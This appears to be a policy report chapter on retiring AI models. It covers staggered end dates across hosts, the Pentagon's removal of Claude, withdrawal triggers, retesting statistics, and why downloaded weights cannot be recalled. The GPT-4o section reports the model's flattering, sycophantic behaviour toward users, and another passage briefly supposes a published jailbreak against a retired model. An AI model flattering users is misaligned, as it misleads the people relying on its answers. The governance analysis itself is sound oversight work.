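Government customers don't automatically get more time before a model is withdrawn. AWS ended Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, on the same day in its main commercial regions and its two GovCloud regions, which serve US government agencies. The end dates it had announced by November for Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 didn't cover GovCloud, so any agencies using those models there might keep them longer. A customer can also negotiate private access with the developer after the public end date, as the Navy did when it paid Microsoft to keep supporting Windows XP.

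On Bedrock, customers may lose access to a model in its notice period if they go 15 days without using it. An operator that keeps an older model as a fallback therefore has to use it at least every two weeks during that period, or the fallback may be unavailable when the operator needs it.

### One model with several end dates

Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, but other companies kept offering it. Google Cloud's *Model deprecations (MaaS)* gives a different date from both Anthropic's and Amazon's.

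| Where customers used Claude 3 Haiku | End date in 2026 | Days after Anthropic's |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own service | 20 April | 0 |
| Google Cloud | 23 August | 125 |
| Bedrock, main regions and GovCloud | 10 September | 143 |
| Bedrock in Seoul, Mumbai and Singapore | 13 November | 207 |
| Bedrock in Canada | 27 November | 221 |

Other models had similar gaps. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Sonnet in July 2025, but AWS scheduled it to run in Canada until 27 November 2026, more than 16 months later. According to Snowflake's *Cortex model deprecations for April 2026*, the data company planned to offer Claude Sonnet 3.5 until 31 March 2026, 154 days after Anthropic retired it.

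A researcher who found a jailbreak for Claude 3 Haiku in June 2026 could have seen the model listed as retired by Anthropic, assumed that nobody still used it, and published the attack. Customers on Bedrock would have remained exposed for almost three more months. An institution's security staff could also overlook a retired model that was still in use if they searched only for models that the developer still sold.

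The gap doesn't prove that Anthropic neglected the model. Developers set the prices for Bedrock's extended period, so Anthropic knew that customers were still using the model. It may well have kept testing the model for them, but it had published no promise to do so.

### OpenEoX and the missing support date

Buyers of ordinary software also struggle to find out when support ends, because each supplier uses its own terms and its own web page. Several technology companies are developing a common format called OpenEoX through OASIS, a technical standards organisation. It records a product's dates in a form that software can read, so an institution can automatically compare them with a list of everything it runs.

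OpenEoX treats general availability, end of sales, end of security support and end of life as separate events. For Claude 3 Haiku in Bedrock's main regions, end of sales would be 10 March 2026, when AWS closed the model to new customers, and end of life would be 10 September. The terms from Anthropic and AWS give no date for the end of security support. An authorizing official needs that date most, because a model can remain available long after anyone has stopped looking for flaws in it.

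For an AI model, the record would also need to name the exact snapshot, as well as the host and region, because dates differ between them. It should give a separate end date for each kind of security support, since a developer might investigate reports for five years but update filters for only one. Suppliers can use OpenEoX to publish these commitments in a consistent format, but it can't make them offer generous ones.

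### How long the Pentagon took to remove Claude

The Pentagon's removal of Claude in 2026 is the best public evidence of how long a large institution needs to stop using a model. The Pentagon removed it because of the contract dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, not because of a safety flaw.

The deadline for removing Anthropic's products moved twice. When Hegseth announced the ban on 27 February, he allowed six months, until 27 August. On 6 March the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, ordered staff to remove the products within 180 days, or by 2 September. An almost identical second memo from Davies, dated 2 April and obtained by Breaking Defense, restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline to 29 September, 214 days after Hegseth's announcement.

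CBS News reported that the March order covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare, as well as contractors' work for the department. The department couldn't simply switch Claude off in most of these systems. Semafor's *US military is using Claude in Iran amid Anthropic feud* (2026) reported that the US military used it in an attack on Iran within hours of the ban. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that in mid-March the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, expected to need more than a month just to begin moving those operations to other models.

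Parts of the military that depended less on Claude could decide quickly. By 20 March, a Marine Corps colonel had told Rozouvan and Barton that the Corps wouldn't use Claude in the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for intelligence analysis and targeting (*US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs as part of Maven*).

Changing the model took little of the time needed to remove Claude from the Pentagon's systems. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* quotes a source close to Palantir who called it "simple to swap out the models". The delay came from disconnecting Claude from each system separately and putting a replacement through the security reviews required to enter a classified network. Palantir also had to rebuild parts of its software because Maven contained many prompts and automated workflows that its developers had built with Claude Code,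 Anthropic's programming tool. Joe Saunders, the head of a defence contractor, estimated that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months, according to Air Force Times.

Many people also didn't want to replace Claude. Some staff did so slowly because they were still using it to build workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay, hoping the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. Others complied and lost time, and some went back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel.

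In August Emil Michael said that the department had deleted over 90 per cent of Anthropic's software, according to Harici's *Pentagon to fully purge Anthropic AI from systems by end of September*. On 10 September he gave a figure of about 90 per cent for classified work and told reporters, including Vincent, that the Maven work had moved "months ago". The two figures may measure different things, but if they don't, progress had almost stopped, as often happens when the hardest systems come last. More than six months after the announcement, roughly a tenth of the classified work still depended on a model the secretary had banned.

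Maven's move was much faster than Saunders's estimate, so a determined institution can move faster than usual, at least for an important system with a well-funded contractor. But Michael had a strong incentive to make the transition sound smooth, and no outsider has published a count of the systems involved.

It is hard to know whether a safety flaw would have led to a faster removal. Staff who thought the order was pointless might have hurried if Claude had been falsifying intelligence summaries. But few safety orders would have the backing of the secretary of war and the president, or several rival suppliers competing to take over the work. An institution that relies heavily on one model should probably plan for removal to take at least six months.

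### Why GPT-4o stayed after its flattery was known

Popularity can also keep a model with a known fault in service. When OpenAI withdrew its flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025, ChatGPT returned to an earlier version of the same model. That version still flattered people more than its successor, GPT-5. On prompts OpenAI designed to invite flattery, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, where a lower score means less flattery.

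OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025. Many users protested, and within days paying customers could choose the old model again. Some had told the company they needed more time to move their work, while others missed GPT-4o's warmth. OpenAI finally removed the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, 190 days after the first attempt. By then, OpenAI reported that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it on a given day.

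Giving users time to move their work to another model is a good reason to delay a withdrawal. Their fondness for a model's warmth is a weaker reason, because the quality they enjoy may be the same one that made the model too ready to agree with them. Users can judge whether a model is useful, but they are less able to notice when it flatters them or leaves facts out of their summaries. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in keeping paying customers happy. The staff who resisted losing Claude had a better case, since nobody had told them of a fault in it, but an institution should expect the same resistance when a model does have a fault.

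### What should trigger a withdrawal

The clearest reason to withdraw a version is a severe flaw that no compensating control contains adequately. Whether a control is adequate depends on the harm that remains and on what the institution would lose without the model. Suppose a frozen summariser saves a ministry $240,000 of staff time a month. Even with a filter in place, a known flaw causes one serious error every two months, at an average cost of $300,000 per error. The flaw costs $150,000 a month, so the ministry could reasonably keep the model while it tests a replacement. If attackers find a way round the filter and cause two errors a month, the monthly cost rises to $600,000 and the ministry should stop using the model.

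This sum doesn't work for deaths or attacks on the wrong target. For those, the official should set a maximum rate in advance and stop the model if the estimated rate exceeds it, however much time the model saves.

The end of safety support is a reason to withdraw a frozen version even if a host will keep serving it for another year, though usually not immediately. The model is no more dangerous the day after support ends, but nobody has promised to keep looking for new flaws, so an absence of warnings means less with each month. From the date support ends, the institution could give the version a status like NIST's "historical" and set a final date for its use in existing systems. It could postpone the final date if it pays someone else to test the version.

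A failed retest is harder to interpret because chance affects the result. Suppose a model may fail no more than 2 per cent of 500 test attacks, or ten. A version with a true failure rate of 1.5 per cent meets the standard but would still fail the test about one time in seven. An institution that tested every quarter and withdrew the model after any failed test would probably withdraw this sound version within two years. It could instead restrict the model's riskiest tasks after a failed test and repeat the test with 5,000 attacks. The same version would exceed the new limit of 100 failures less than once in 200 tries.

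Operators also need triggers for retesting between scheduled dates. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers for disclosure or a new evaluation: a change in what a system can do, a drift in its behaviour, and a change to one of its components. They had hosted services in mind, but an operator could apply all three to a frozen model, because its tools and filters change even though its weights don't. If a hosted service fails a retest, the operator has good reason to act even if the tester can't confirm which version answered, because users get whatever the tester got.

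### Who can order it, and the harm of doing it suddenly

A developer can quickly withdraw a model from a service it runs, as Anthropic did when the government restricted Fable 5. If the model runs in an enclave, the developer can only recommend withdrawal. An authorizing official can stop one system, but the same model may run in dozens of others under different officials, some of whom will be reluctant to give it up.

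The Pentagon's order avoided this problem because it came from Davies, the chief information officer of the whole department, who also kept the sole power to grant exemptions. According to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026), Davies would allow them only "in rare and extraordinary circumstances", for mission-critical work with no viable alternative. This arrangement is sensible for a severe flaw because a commander who depends on a model has a strong reason to delay its removal, and a central official can compare requests from different units. But one person may not be able to judge hundreds of requests quickly, so the department would need staff who can test the flaw on the task in question.

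When a model is withdrawn because of a dangerous flaw, a unit with an exemption is still exposed to that flaw. This differs from the case of a unit that kept Claude for an extra month, which was using the same model that evaluators had approved. An exemption for a flawed model should therefore cover only tasks for which someone has shown that a control works.

Sudden removal can also do serious harm. Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it a priority that troops should not lose important tools "in the middle of major combat operations". Anthropic stood to lose the military's business, but the danger was real because the military was using Claude in Iran at the time.

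Replacing a model also carries a risk in the first weeks. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, studies automation bias, people's tendency to trust machines too much. She told Scientific American that the risk of automation bias could rise slightly during the change. People who have used a model for months know which of its answers to check. They will keep looking for the old model's mistakes while the new one makes different ones.

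Software can also fail when it is switched to a new model. Under the version of Anthropic's programming interface dated 21 October 2026, a request that includes "temperature", a setting for how random the answers are, returns an error. An integrator that wrote this setting into its software years earlier would have to remove it before a new model could answer.

An institution can avoid much of the conflict between a quick withdrawal and an orderly one by removing the model from its most dangerous tasks first. Suppose a flaw causes ten incidents a month, eight of them in agents that can send messages or change records. If the institution phases out every use at an even pace over seven months, about the time the Pentagon allowed, it can expect 35 incidents. If it stops the agents on the first day and phases out the rest over the same period, it can expect seven. The staff who lose the agents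 will have to do that work by hand or with a second model, but everyone else will have time to switch.

Withdrawing a version shouldn't destroy the exact copy that investigators would need to rerun a case after an accident. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models for the long term. An institution with its own copy could keep that copy offline, along with the instructions, filters and logs, and let only investigators use it.

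### Why nobody can recall downloaded weights

A provider can withdraw a hosted model by refusing requests to it. A developer cannot shut down copies that others have downloaded, because those copies can run without contacting the developer. Bedrock stopped offering Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on 7 July 2026, but anyone who had downloaded the model can still run it.

The developer can take the file off its website, change the licence for future versions and warn the public. These steps reduce new downloads, at least from the official source, but do not remove existing copies. Other people may have put the file on their own sites, retrained it or stored it at lower precision. A search by cryptographic hash finds only exact copies, so it would miss an altered version, even one with the original flaw.

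Suppose 1,000 institutions have downloaded a model and 600 of them have registered with its developer. If 90 per cent of the registered institutions remove the model after a warning, and 20 per cent of the other 400 remove it after seeing a public notice, 380 will still be running it. Better registration would reduce that number more than a stronger warning to the institutions already registered.

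A single institution can remove a frozen model from its own systems, but it has to find every copy. An administrator can delete the approved file from the main server and miss a copy on a backup, a test machine or a field team's laptop. The institution should record each copy when someone makes it, including retrained or compressed versions, and have someone check each location before it declares the model removed. For a deployed unit without a network connection, that check may have to wait until the equipment is returned.
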